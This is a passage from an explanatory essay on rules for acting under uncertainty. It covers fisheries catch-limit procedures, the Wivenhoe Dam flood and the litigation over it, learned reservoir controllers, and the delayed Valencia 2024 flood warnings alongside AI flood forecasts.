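A 90% range produces twice as many false alarms as a 95% range, but detects a real change sooner. NAFO also treats it as exceptional when the commission sets a limit that didn't come from the procedure, so governments can't quietly abandon the rule.

Numerical tests still leave room for judgement. In 2025, a Canadian halibut survey missed some areas where the fish live. NAFO's scientists accepted the result because a similar gap in 2019 had made little difference. They also compared 15 recent survey results with the projections of two population models. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, the survey result fell within the model's 95% range, about as expected. It fell within the 80% range in only 19, when about 24 would be expected. This is weak evidence of a problem because both models were compared with the same 15 results,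 but it is a reason to keep watching. The scientists concluded that nothing exceptional was happening.

The bluefin rule restricts the commission most. ICCAT must adopt the catch limit set by the formula unless its scientists report exceptional circumstances. If they report a decline that calls for action and governments can't agree on what to do, the limit for the affected area falls by 10% the following year. Governments that want to keep fishing can benefit from deadlock in an ordinary negotiation, but under this rule it reduces their catch.

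The arrangement gives scientists unusual power because they control the only way to set the rule aside, but they don't answer for the result in the way governments do. The commission chose the goals and adopted the procedure, so it remains accountable for the limit, and its members are responsible for making their fleets comply.

### The mackerel dispute

Northeast Atlantic mackerel is an example of what can happen without an agreed rule. In *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), ICES, the intergovernmental body that advises on these stocks, advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026, 70% less than it advised for 2025. It estimated that there were 2.74 million tonnes of spawning fish, below the danger level for the stock of 3.07 million.

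At the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission's annual meeting in November 2025, the EU proposed a limit in line with this advice. Most members opposed it, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025), which gives only the EU's side. A month later the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on 299,010 tonnes, 71% above the advice. Europêche complained in *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field* (2025) that EU fleets would follow the ICES figure while their competitors used the higher one.

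The four governments' number, 299,010 tonnes, was an alternative that ICES had listed. It came from reducing fishing pressure in proportion to the shortfall in the stock. ICES's own advice used a stricter rule for stocks below the danger level, aiming for a 50% chance of recovery by 2027. ICES estimated that the higher catch raised the chance that the stock would still be below that level from 50% to 57%. Even a complete ban on fishing left a 39% chance. Each side could therefore point to a scientific calculation that supported the limit it preferred. If they had chosen between the two rules before anyone knew the stock estimate, they would have found it harder to pick a rule for the catch limit it produced.

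The science was in dispute too. The Pelagic Advisory Council's *PelAC MIRIA Statement 2026* (2026) objected that the group drafting the advice had overruled the expert working group on which past years to use when predicting the number of young fish. ICES chose recent years because the stock had been producing few young. ICES acknowledged that the advice was sensitive to such assumptions, because over 40% of the spawning stock forecast for 2027 consisted of fish whose numbers it had assumed.

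In September 2026, ICES doubled its advised mackerel catch to 352,938 tonnes for 2027 and put the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes. A year earlier, it had forecast a 2026 spawning stock of 2.75 million tonnes under its own advice and 2.73 million under the higher limit that four governments chose. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reports that Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, said the new figures vindicated the governments' decision. They don't, because the choice of limit changed the forecast by only about 20,000 tonnes and so can't explain a stock more than 400,000 tonnes larger than either forecast. More young fish, a revised estimate or both probably account for the difference.

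### What agreement in advance can't settle

A procedure sets the total catch but doesn't divide it. The Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* records that the four governments allotted themselves 79.45% of their mackerel limit. Russia then set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, or about 22.6% of the limit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Those five quotas together exceeded the limit, even before counting any catch by the EU and Greenland. In August 2026, the commission capped Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred other members from refuelling boats that exceeded it.

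From 2012 to 2015, ICES advised governments to follow an earlier management plan for mackerel, but the countries did not agree on quotas and each declared its own. Catches were between 34% and 73% above the top of the range that the plan allowed. ICCAT has a strict procedure for bluefin, but even it has failed to agree on shares of Atlantic yellowfin tuna, and fleets have exceeded the yellowfin catch limit for 12 years (Bylett 2026, *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*). NAFO members can exempt themselves from a measure by objecting within 60 days.

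It is hard to tell from these cases how much a procedure helps by itself. Halibut fleets caught 14,513 tonnes in 2025, under the limit of 14,791, but governments that can agree on a formula may be the ones that would have cooperated without one.

The four mackerel governments have asked ICES to test a long-term rule, including simulations in which fleets persistently exceed the advised catch by 10%, 20% or 30%. Those simulations are wise, given that catches have averaged 39% above the advice since 2010. The full test was unfinished in June 2026, when five governments, including Greenland's, asked for a quicker study of interim rules that would keep some fishing open even when the stock is low. ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules* (2026) states that the results would not change ICES's main advice, because not all the relevant managers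 had joined the request.

### Harvest rules designed by reinforcement learning

Scientists can usually test only the rules that somebody thought of. Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, could search more widely. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on a simulated population of walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch in Alberta's lakes. Walleye are hard to manage because they occasionally produce far more young than usual. In the simulation, each year had a 2.5% chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number.

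The researchers compared five rules. The first always takes the same share of the stock. The second, a standard Canadian rule, stops fishing when the stock is very low and increases the catch rate in a straight line as the stock recovers. The third has the same shape, but a computer search chose its three settings. The last two are small neural networks trained on 6 million simulated years. One receives only the surveyed weight of the stock, and the other also receives the average weight of a fish.

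They scored each rule for three goals over 500 simulations of 1,000 years each. The steady-catch score gives each extra tonne caught in a year less credit than the one before, so doubling a year's catch raises its value by about half. The trophy score counts only fish more than ten years old. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
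| Constant share | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Standard Canadian rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Same shape, tuned by computer | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Learned, stock weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Learned, stock weight and average fish weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

The neural networks did no better than simple formulas for total catch or steady catch. Tuning three numbers in the standard rule raised total catch by 11%, and the networks could not improve on that. But for trophy fish, the network with both measurements scored 32% higher than the next best rule. After a huge breeding year, average weight drops because the lake is full of small fish. The network learned a rule that delays fishing until they have grown, then allows very heavy fishing, mostly 8 to 15 years after the breeding year.

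The gain may come more from the extra measurement, average weight, than from the learning. None of the simple rules could use average weight, and the researchers didn't test a handwritten rule that did, such as "wait until the average fish is large". The search for the best settings also seems to have been incomplete, because the tuned rule did worse on trophy fish than the standard rule, even though the standard settings were among the options searched.

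The learned strategy might also be unpopular, since it alternates between years without fishing and bursts that take around three-quarters of the fish large enough to catch. The researchers chose the three goals themselves, without consulting anglers. They also trained and tested the networks on the same population model, whereas ICCAT's rule had to work on 48 models. A learned rule would need to pass a similar test before a commission could responsibly adopt it.

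Later work has not filled this gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares seven approaches, including a fixed catch at half the maximum sustainable level, but it uses an even simpler model fishery that represents the stock as a single number. The comparison is meant to show how much experience each method needs, so it offers little guidance on real quotas.

### Slow rules in a warming sea

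Critics argue that fixed rules react too slowly as the climate changes, and the arithmetic supports them. If warming permanently halved the catch that a stock can sustain, the halibut rule, which allows a maximum cut of 10% a year, would need seven years to halve the catch limit. The 2010 version, with its 5% cap, would have needed 14. Averaging several years of surveys adds further delay. The Atlantic bluefin rule can cut the limit by 35%, but only once every three years.

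Supporters reply that scientists can include such changes in the simulations and reject rules that respond too slowly. This is called robustness testing, and it is why the southern bluefin committee could leave the limit unchanged in 2012. The mackerel governments have asked for similar tests with different assumptions about breeding and growth. The rules' slowness also has to be compared with annual negotiation, which can in theory respond at once but did not stop mackerel catches from exceeding the advice year after year.

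Robustness tests cover only the changes that someone thought to simulate, and the definition of success can hide a decline. ICCAT measures bluefin against a target that moves with the number of young fish the stock currently produces. If warming reduces that number, the target falls too, and a much smaller stock can still count as healthy. That is reasonable if the ocean can no longer support more fish, since a cut in fishing wouldn't bring them back, but it is dangerous if the decline is temporary or due to overfishing.

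Tests also go out of date. ICES evaluated a long-term mackerel strategy in 2020, but by December 2025 the four governments had accepted that it was no longer precautionary, after heavy catches and changes to the stock assessment. Southern bluefin scientists review their whole procedure every six years and may need another three years to replace it. In the meantime, they rely on the annual check to detect when conditions at sea no longer match their simulations.

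## Dams: acting on forecasts under an operating manual

Fisheries commissions have months to apply a rule they agreed in advance. Engineers running a dam during a flood also work under rules approved beforehand, but they may have only hours to decide and depend on a rainfall forecast that could be wrong.

### Storing water or making room for a flood

Many dams supply drinking water and also hold back floods. A full lake is best for the first purpose and an empty one for the second. Engineers keep track of the lake with a water balance:

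change in storage = inflow − release

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, Australia, is used for both water supply and flood control. According to the New South Wales Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), the lake holds 1,165,000 megalitres (million litres) at its normal full level and can take another 1,160,000 before the water gets close to the emergency spillways. Damaging floods begin in urban areas when the river carries more than about 4,000 cubic metres a second.

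Suppose a storm sends 8,000 cubic metres a second into a full lake for three days, while creeks below the dam add 1,000 to the river. One cubic metre a second for an hour is 3.6 megalitres, so the storm brings 2,073,600 megalitres. The lake has room for 1,160,000 of that, so the engineers have to release the other 913,600 before the storm ends. The table shows three ways to do this, with flows in cubic metres a second.

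| When the engineers start | Release during the storm | Flow through the city | Cost if the rain never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before, at 1,000 | about 2,500 | about 3,500 | 22% of the stored supply |
| When the storm arrives | about 3,500 | about 4,500 | None |
| One day into the storm | about 5,300 | about 6,300 | None |

Only the early release prevents a flood in the city, but it is also the only choice that wastes water if the forecast is wrong. Waiting a day makes the flood much worse, because the engineers then have two days instead of three to release the same volume. Whether to release early depends on how likely the storm is and on the value of the water, which is far higher in a drought.

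### Brisbane, January 2011

In early January 2011, heavy rain fell across the Brisbane River basin, with extreme downpours from 9 to 11 January. Four flood engineers took shifts running Wivenhoe Dam and the smaller Somerset Dam upstream. Seqwater, the public authority that owns both dams, employed two of the engineers. SunWater, a contractor, employed the senior engineer, and the State of Queensland employed the fourth. They had rainfall forecasts, readings from rain and river gauges, and a conventional flood model, but no AI, and they decided on the releases themselves.

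They also had an 86-page manual, which the flood engineers had drafted with state officials. It ranked their goals: dam safety first, then preventing urban flooding, limiting disruption to rural areas, ending the flood with a full lake, and protecting wildlife. The predicted peak level of the lake determined which goal took priority. If the predicted peak was below 68.5 metres, the engineers were to keep low rural bridges open. Between 68.5 and 74 metres, they were to protect urban areas. Above 74 metres, they had to protect the dam, even if that meant flooding the city. If the lake reached 75.7 metres, the first of three earth banks would begin to wash away and release water that nobody could control.

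The manual told the engineers to predict the lake level using the best rainfall forecast available, and to change strategy as the forecasts changed.

For most of 8 and 9 January the engineers released about 1,300 cubic metres a second. Inflow later exceeded 10,000 cubic metres a second on two days, and by 11 January they had to make very large releases to save the dam. On 11 and 12 January the river flooded many homes and businesses in Brisbane and neighbouring Ipswich. In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court of New South Wales found that Wivenhoe contributed between 39% and 51% of the peak flow at the last gauge before the city. The engineers could not have controlled the rest, because about half of the river's catchment lies below the dam.

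### The 2019 finding of negligence

Rodriguez & Sons, a sporting goods shop in Brisbane, sued Seqwater, SunWater and the State on behalf of more than 6,500 flood victims. It sued in New South Wales, probably because Queensland had no class action law at the time, according to the legal journal Hearsay.

The trial judge found all three liable in November 2019. He found that the engineers had not used rainfall forecasts to choose strategies and guide releases, as the manual required, and had not prioritised preventing urban flooding over keeping rural bridges open. He called these systemic failures to apply a manual that the engineers had drafted themselves, and did not regard them as reasonable mistakes made under pressure.

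To show that this caused the damage, the shop's expert simulated other ways of running the dams. The judge accepted that three of these simulations showed what a competent engineer would have done, and the shop stayed dry in the one that started earliest.

The judge assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the State. SunWater and the State then agreed to pay A$440 million, according to Lawyerly, a legal news site. A judge approved the settlement on 4 May 2021, according to the claimants' lawyers, Maurice Blackburn. Only Seqwater took its appeal to a hearing.

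### Why Seqwater won its appeal

In September 2021 the Court of Appeal reversed the finding against Seqwater. It disagreed with the trial judge about how to read the manual and about how careless a public authority has to be before it is liable.

The dispute over the manual concerned how to predict the lake's peak level. The trial judge thought engineers had to assume that they would release no water. Suppose they are releasing 1,300 cubic metres a second and expect the lake to be at 68 metres tomorrow. Assuming no release adds a day's outflow, 112,320 megalitres, to the predicted volume and raises the predicted level by about a metre. At 69 metres, their priority changes from rural bridges to the city. Over a four-day forecast, the assumption adds at least four times as much water.

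The trial judge had a good reason for this reading of the manual. The release depends on the strategy, the strategy on the predicted level, and the predicted level on the release, so two careful engineers could start with different release plans and end up with different strategies for the same storm. But the appeal judges found nothing in the manual that required engineers to ignore water they were releasing. The findings of negligence for 6 to 9 January relied on the trial judge's reading, and without it the evidence didn't show that a flood engineer would have had to act differently.

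The appeal judges also rejected a finding about 2 January, when an engineer ended an earlier flood operation with the lake 10 centimetres above its full level. They noted that nobody can measure a lake that precisely and that forecasts did not predict significant rain.

The two courts agreed about forecasts, however. Seqwater had argued that engineers could choose a strategy based on the rain that had already fallen. The appeal judges held that the manual required engineers to take predicted rain into account, so Seqwater's victory doesn't entitle dam operators to ignore forecasts. The manual also allowed engineers to make releases that would lower the lake below its full level during a flood event, but did not require them to.

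### The test for a public authority

Under Queensland's ordinary negligence law, a court asks whether a reasonable person would have taken more care. Section 36 of the state's Civil Liability Act 2003 sets a different test for public authorities. An authority is liable only if its conduct was "so unreasonable that no public or other authority" with the same functions could properly consider it reasonable. The trial judge held that this section did not apply to the claim. The Court of Appeal held that it did, and explained the difference with four grades of conduct:

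| Conduct | Liable under the ordinary test? | Liable under section 36? |
|---|---|---|
| The correct course, even if harm was foreseeable | No | No |
| An error of judgement that was not unreasonable | No | No |
| Something a reasonable person taking precautions would not have done | Yes | No |
| Something the court can't imagine anyone in that position thinking reasonable | Yes | Yes |

Because of the factor in the third row, a public authority might not have to pay for damage it caused by running a dam carelessly, whereas a private company would.

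This is partly why departing from the manual did not by itself prove negligence. Even the trial judge, who applied the stricter ordinary test, accepted that an engineer who followed a reasonable but mistaken reading of the manual in good faith might not be negligent. The NSW Court of Appeal went further, treating the manual as a practical document for engineers that gave some firm instructions but left other matters to professional judgement. A breach of the manual was therefore evidence about the engineers' conduct, but the court still had to decide whether that conduct was unreasonable enough to meet the section 36 test.

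The manual allowed the senior engineer to depart from its rules, but only after trying to contact Seqwater's chairperson and the head of a state department. Nobody took those steps in January 2011, although the engineers considered it at one stage.

Responsibility was also hard to divide among people who worked as a team. Seqwater argued that no single breach on a single shift had been shown to cause the damage. The court rejected that argument because the four engineers had acted by consensus. But on the question of negligence, the court counted it in Seqwater's favour that its two engineers had followed the strategy of the senior engineer, who worked for SunWater.

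Queensland's government lawyers, Crown Law, welcomed the wider protection, noting in *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)* that it gives public authorities, including the State, more scope to defend negligence claims.

Rodriguez & Sons asked the High Court, Australia's highest, to hear a further appeal. The High Court of Australia's *Results of Applications Listed at Canberra* (2022) records that the court refused on 12 April 2022 and ordered the shop to pay costs. Hearsay quotes the judges as saying they refused because the case was not suitable for considering section 36. The refusal ended the claim against Seqwater, but the High Court has not endorsed the Court of Appeal's interpretation.

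The earlier settlement still stands, according to *Wivenhoe Dam*, a page by Omni Bridgeway, which funded the litigation. The claimants therefore recovered only about half of their damages, from the two defendants that had settled before the appeal. Insurance News reported that SunWater later failed to make its insurers cover its claim, and that the High Court refused to hear that case too.

### Forecast-informed operations in the United States

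After the flood, investigators recommended that Seqwater's next manuals address how much discretion engineers should have and when they should release water early based on forecasts. The Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, an Australian research centre, lists the recommendation in its database.

US agencies have tested one answer, called forecast-informed reservoir operations, at Lake Mendocino in northern California. The US Army Corps of Engineers controls the lake's flood releases, and a local agency, Sonoma Water, manages its water supply. The Corps's traditional rule set the winter storage limit by date, regardless of the forecast. In December 2012, the Corps followed that rule and released storm water to restore space for floodwater. The next year was extremely dry, and the region badly needed the water the Corps had released.

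For the winter of 2019–20, the Corps allowed the lake to hold up to about 14,000 megalitres above its usual winter limit of about 84,000. Operators could keep the extra water while the forecast was dry, but had to release it before a large storm. They could therefore use the forecast to decide how much water to store and when to release it, but not to change the limits on flow downstream, the space reserved for the largest floods or the Corps's authority over flood releases.

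Chris Delaney of Sonoma Water and his colleagues described a way to make such decisions in 2020. Their method uses an ensemble of 61 river forecasts, each covering 15 days. A computer counts the forecasts in which the lake rises above a critical level, and recommends a release if their share exceeds an agreed risk. Suppose the agreed risk is 10% and the lake exceeds the critical level in 12 of the 61 forecasts, or about 20%. Operators would then release enough water to reduce that number to six. People, rather than a machine-learning model, wrote this rule and chose the acceptable risk.

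At the end of the 2019–20 winter, Lake Mendocino held about 19% more water than it would have under the old rule. This result was measured at a real reservoir, but one dry winter provides little evidence about floods. Delaney and colleagues simulated the years from 1985 to 2010 and found that the method raised median storage at the end of the flood season by 33% without markedly changing how often places downstream flooded. Those 26 years included few very large floods, so the evidence that the method increases supply is stronger than the evidence that it is safe in the worst storms.

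The approach also depends on the local weather. Most of Lake Mendocino's large storms are atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that forecasters can often predict several days ahead. Operators of a dam that fills mainly from sudden thunderstorms would get much less warning and have less time to empty the extra space.

### Learned controllers in simulation

Researchers are also training models to choose the releases themselves. The three systems below have been tested only in simulations or on historical data.

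*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a controller for a simulated dam. The controller sets the water release based on the lake level, recent demand and the time of year. Over 13 one-year test runs, it scored higher than four simple rules and was much better at preventing overflows. One rule released random amounts, two each released a constant amount, and the fourth followed recent demand. But none of them resembled a real operating manual, and the controller received no weather forecast. The researchers had records based on expert operators' decisions but did not include those operators in the comparison.

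*MARLIN* (Fu, Lin and Xiong, 2026) describes a system for controlling networks of reservoirs. Each reservoir has its own learned controller, which coordinates with its neighbours through rules inspired by flocks of starlings. A language model reads weather forecasts, regulations, news and social media, then adjusts how strongly each rule applies. In experiments on US Geological Survey data, the system responded to floods 68% faster and needed 35% less computing than the alternatives.

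The case for this design is weaker than those figures suggest. The researchers argue that uncertainty grows rapidly downstream when channels lose more water, but their formula gives the opposite result. If an upstream release is 10 megalitres too large, a channel that delivers 90% of the water passes on an error of 9 megalitres, while one that delivers half passes on only 5. The language model also creates a risk that a false social media report of a chemical spill will influence how much water a dam releases. An operator would need to check such reports before the controllers acted on them.

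Shi (2025), in *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems*, developed a controller with two neural networks for gates and pumps on a coastal river system in South Florida. The first network was trained on hourly records to predict water levels for any schedule of gate openings and pumping. The second proposes a schedule for the next 24 hours, and the first predicts the resulting water levels. Training penalised the second network when the predicted level rose above 3.5 feet or fell below zero. Without the lower limit, the second network could have prevented floods by draining the river.

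At one station, the water was above the upper limit for 96 hours in the test period and below the lower limit for 1,346. With the learned schedules, the predicted totals were 22 and 299 hours. The controller processed the more than two years of test data in about five seconds. A conventional search method would have taken an estimated 30 hours and performed worse.

These results depend on the first network being accurate for schedules that nobody has tried. It was accurate for schedules that operators had used, predicting 100 hours above the upper limit when the true figure was 96. But the second network may have found schedules that seem to work only because the first misjudges them. The test also appears to have used recorded rain and tides instead of forecasts, which would remove the uncertainty that made the decisions at Wivenhoe difficult.

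### Hourly plans and six-hour crews

Shi's controller can propose a different gate opening for every hour, but Shi notes that people typically take around six hours to adjust a gate. An hourly plan can therefore be accurate but irrelevant, because crews may not be able to follow it in time. The published scores also cover only the first hour of each plan, which would be over before a crew could respond.

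Shi proposes to convert the plan by holding each gate at a fixed opening for six hours, chosen so that the total of opening multiplied by time stays the same. Suppose the controller wants a gate open by 0, 0, 3, 3, 0 and 0 feet in successive hours. The total is 6 foot-hours, so the crew would open the gate by 1 foot and leave it there for all six hours. People can follow this schedule, but Shi has not tested the method.

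It may not move the same amount of water. Flow through a gate depends on both the opening and the difference in water level between its two sides, and on this river the tide keeps changing that difference. Shi found that the controller opened the gates most around low tide. At high tide, an open gate can let water flow back upstream from the ocean. In the example, the crew would leave the gate open for four hours when the controller would have shut it, and those hours could include high tide.

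Running the six-hour schedule through the first network again before sending it to the crew would be a simple check that takes seconds. It would be better to train the controller to propose only schedules that a crew can carry out, starting at least six hours ahead. The controller could then choose the best six-hour opening for the expected tides instead of averaging a plan designed for much faster gates. Remotely operated gates could follow the hourly plan directly, but operators would have less time to question each move, so the gates would need a safety filter to keep them within fixed limits.

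## Public warnings: who decides to issue them

A dam crew can act on a forecast by moving a gate, but a flood warning works only if thousands of people understand it and leave a street, a basement or a car in time. Often one body has the authority to predict the flood, another to warn the public and a third to tell people what to do, so a correct forecast can go unused while one body waits for another.

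### Forecasting, warning and ordering

A forecast describes what the weather or a river will probably do. An institution with legal authority issues an official warning to tell the public that the danger is serious enough to act on. A protective order requires people to do something specific, such as leave a neighbourhood or stay off a road.

| Act | United States | Spain | Where delay enters |
|---|---|---|---|
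| Forecasting the hazard | National Weather Service (NWS) | AEMET, the state weather agency, for rain; river basin authorities for rivers | Missing measurements, models that disagree |
| Warning the public | NWS; state and local authorities can also send phone alerts | AEMET for weather; regional governments for emergency phone alerts | Waiting for certainty, approval, wording, translation |
| Ordering protective action | Governors or local officials | Usually regional governments | Meetings, confusion over who has the power |

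This separation leaves the orders to officials who know the area and answer to its voters, but people may get several messages about the same storm as a result. GAO's *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, notes that state and local phone alerts may contain essential information, such as evacuation orders, that differs from what the NWS provides.

### How likely a disaster has to be

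The cost-loss rule, which sets the threshold for hurricane evacuations, works for any warning. Under this rule, protective action is justified when the probability of the hazard exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would avoid. If protection costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 20, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The table shows the totals for 100 occasions with the same forecast.

| Chance of disaster | Cost of protecting every time | Loss from never protecting | Cheaper choice |
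|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 40 | Don't protect |
| 5% | 100 | 100 | Either |
| 10% | 100 | 200 | Protect |
| 30% | 100 | 600 | Protect |

At 10%, officials who always act will be wrong 90 times out of 100 and still halve the total cost.

A model can estimate the probability, but not the cost of acting or the loss that acting would prevent. Suppose that closing a city for a day costs €1 million and would prevent €20 million of damage to vehicles and stock. Closing is then justified if the probability is above 5%. If the closure would also save two lives, and officials value each at €10 million, the avoided loss doubles and the threshold falls to 2.5%. Officials can't determine whether €10 million is the right figure by measuring the atmosphere.

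The harms and benefits of a warning also fall on different people. A waiter may lose a day's pay, while a family in a basement flat gets most of the benefit. A needless warning may also make people slower to respond to the next one, and officials have to guess how much slower. Forecasters have their own reasons to prefer a particular threshold for issuing warnings, since prosecutors have sometimes charged scientists after a disaster. A body that answers to the public should therefore set the threshold, preferably before the storm.

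Delay also changes the calculation. In an invented example, at noon there is a 20% chance of a flood, and a warning would avoid a loss of 20 if the flood came, so its expected benefit is 4. By 8 p.m. the flood is certain, but so many people are already trapped that a warning would avoid a loss of only 3. Protection costs 1 at either time, so warning at noon has a higher expected net benefit (3) than waiting until 8 p.m. (2).

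### Valencia, 29 October 2024

Shortly after 7:30 a.m. on 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency, AEMET, issued a red warning, its highest level, for extreme rain in the province of Valencia. The University of Valencia had already cancelled that day's classes because of the forecast. The regional government's emergency committee met at 5 p.m. The government's alert reached phones at 8:11 p.m., more than 12 hours after the red warning. By then, water had filled streets and garages in towns south of the city of Valencia.

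Investigators count 232 deaths, and in September 2026 the judge was considering adding eight more (Pellicer Terol, 2026, *La jueza de la DANA estudia sumar ocho fallecidos más*; "dana" is the Spanish term for this type of storm). Carlos Mazón, the region's president at the time, has told the court that there was no causal link between his conduct and 41 deaths after 8 p.m. (Pitarch, 2026, *Mazón se estrena ante la jueza de la dana*). If those 41 were all the deaths after 8 p.m., about four in five victims had died before the alert arrived.

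The rain warning was accurate, but officials needed river measurements to decide which streets to clear. Little rain fell in many of the towns where people died; the water came down a ravine from storms further inland. The regional government has blamed the basin authority for failing to report the ravine's flow for part of the afternoon. Still, the red warning was reason enough to call the committee together in the morning and watch the ravines closely.

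The investigating judge in Catarroja has focused on the regional government. Her main suspects are Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister responsible for emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, Pradas's senior emergencies official. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that the judge sees clear signs that they could have prevented deaths in the district of La Torre. She found that officials did not know their own powers and that the phone alert was poorly worded.

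The alert's wording mattered because it told people to avoid travelling, and staying put can be fatal in a garage, though it is good advice on a third floor. Marco (2026) reports in *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* that the judge considers it the wrong measure for ground floors and garages. Barrionuevo (2026) describes in *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* a ruling in which the judge argued that an alert telling people to go upstairs could have saved lives. Sending the same text earlier would therefore have helped some people and might have endangered others.

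Two years on, the case has not reached trial. Pellicer Terol (2026) reported in *La macrocausa por la DANA en Valencia alcanza 71 tomos* that it had produced 690 statements and 71 volumes by late October 2026, and that several lawyers doubted the investigation would close before April 2027. Mazón accepts responsibility for the emergency only hypothetically, and only from 8 p.m. He is still a member of the regional parliament, so he has the right to have a higher court handle any case against him. Marco (2026) reported in *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida* that in November the judge declined to investigate mayors, reasoning that they had no legal duty to protect the public in this emergency. She was also examining a failed meeting that the regional government had called to warn of danger at the Forata dam.

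These are an investigating judge's provisional findings, and a trial court could reject them. But the times of the two warnings are not in dispute, and a more accurate rain forecast would not have shortened the gap between them.

### The WMO's position on AI

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) wants national weather and river services to use AI and to remain in charge of warnings. In October 2025 its member states approved technical regulations meant to support those services' role in issuing warnings and to have countries write that role into national law, according to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025). At the same meeting, they resolved that AI must complement existing forecasting methods, not replace them. A month later, WMO (2025) stressed the importance of a "single official and authoritative voice" in a call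 to companies and researchers.

WMO's guide *Artificial intelligence* gives people four tasks: evaluating AI outputs, interpreting their uncertainty, considering who is vulnerable locally, and acting on the information. It does not set a probability at which a country should warn the public, so each government still has to choose its own threshold.

The WMO's position allows private forecasts as an input. The organization has run a pilot with Google and the national services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Vietnam. In a separate study, WMO experts are examining whether river forecasts from companies and universities can be added to the system weather services use to share official products. The WMO has an interest in the outcome because national services are its core constituency.

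### How Google's flood forecasts reach people

Google's river model is a learned system that predicts each river's daily flow from rainfall and temperature forecasts and facts about the land, such as soil type. Google Research's *Flood forecasting resources* lists several ways to get the results. Anyone can open Flood Hub, a public website with river forecasts up to seven days ahead and flash flood forecasts for densely populated areas up to 24 hours ahead. People can also sign up for email alerts, and Google shares flood information through Search and Maps. Separately, Google displays official warnings that authorities issue in a standard format.

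National services can connect their own software to the forecasts. Since June 2026, they have also been able to download the model's code and train it on their own river data without sharing them with Google, according to Nearing and Cohen's *The next chapter in flood resilience* (2026). The Czech weather service helped test the code and connected it to Delft-FEWS, software that many flood agencies already use. Nearing and Cohen, who work at Google, report that the model's forecasts in the Czech Republic were about as good as those of traditional models tuned to local rivers.

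A Czech forecaster can compare the model's forecast with a local model's before issuing a warning. Someone who opens Flood Hub at home sees the forecast without that check, so its accuracy matters more. In *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) re-scored the version that Google's researchers described in 2024. Google's researchers had counted a flood as correctly predicted if the model's flow and the river's flow each crossed its own flood threshold within two days of each other. Li and colleagues required both flows to cross the same threshold, based on measured flows, on the same day. The table covers estimates of the current day's flow, which should be easier to get right than forecasts.

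| Size of flood | Warnings that were right, Google's criteria | Warnings that were right, stricter criteria | Floods detected, Google's criteria | Floods detected, stricter criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 32% | 7% | 34% | 6% |
| Once in 50 years | 21% | 2% | 21% | 5% |
| Once in 100 years | 17% | 1% | 14% | 6% |

If acting on a warning costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, the warning is worth acting on when it is right more than 5% of the time. All three kinds of warning exceed that threshold under Google's criteria, but only the 10-year warning does under the stricter criteria.

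Under the same-day rule, a flood predicted one day early counts as both a false alarm and a missed flood, although a family that moved upstairs a day early would be safe. A 100-year warning followed by a 40-year flood counts as false too. Google's criteria can hide large errors in the size of a flood. If a river's true 10-year flow is 1,000 cubic metres a second and the model's is 700, a prediction of 750 counts as correct when the river carries 1,050. An official using that prediction to decide which streets will flood would choose too few.

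Missed floods are the bigger worry for the public. Even by Google's criteria, the model missed about two-thirds of 10-year floods, so a map showing no warning was not good evidence that a river was safe. Li and colleagues found that the model still beat GloFAS, the main public global system, under either set of criteria. Flood Hub now runs a newer model, which they did not test. Nearing and Cohen report that the newer model gives reliable forecasts six days further ahead on rivers with gauges, but only one day further ahead on rivers without them, where people have the fewest alternatives.

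### Open forecasts or one official voice

The case for open access is strongest where the official service is weak. Google's system covers more than 80 countries, and some of them can't afford a flood model of their own. A public forecast also gives people another source of warning if an official is slow to act, and outside scientists can check it, as Li and colleagues did. Private forecasts can be better than official ones, as Google DeepMind's hurricane tracks were in 2025.

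The Valencia case supports this argument less than it seems to. AEMET's red warning was public all day, but many people carried on with their routines. A second map of the same storm might not have changed what they did, although a forecast for the ravine itself could have.

Supporters of a single official source of warnings worry about contradictory messages. If a company's map shows a severe flood and the weather service's shows nothing, people may lose time looking for confirmation or believe whichever message is more convenient. The official service can also account for local conditions that a global model may not include, such as a closed floodgate or a festival on the riverbank. It has a public duty to keep issuing warnings, whereas a company can withdraw a free product.

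The two positions conflict less than they appear to, since the WMO supports open data and open-source tools. It objects to anyone without legal authority issuing warnings. But a forecast can look like a warning, and an email that describes a river as dangerous will probably affect its reader the same way whether or not the sender has that authority.

Keeping forecasts open and clearly labelled seems better than restricting them, because secrecy would harm people whose government provides no other forecasts. Official services could help by announcing when they have examined an alarming private forecast and disagree with it. At present, when an agency is silent, residents can't tell whether it expects no flood or hasn't checked.

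### The map with invented towns

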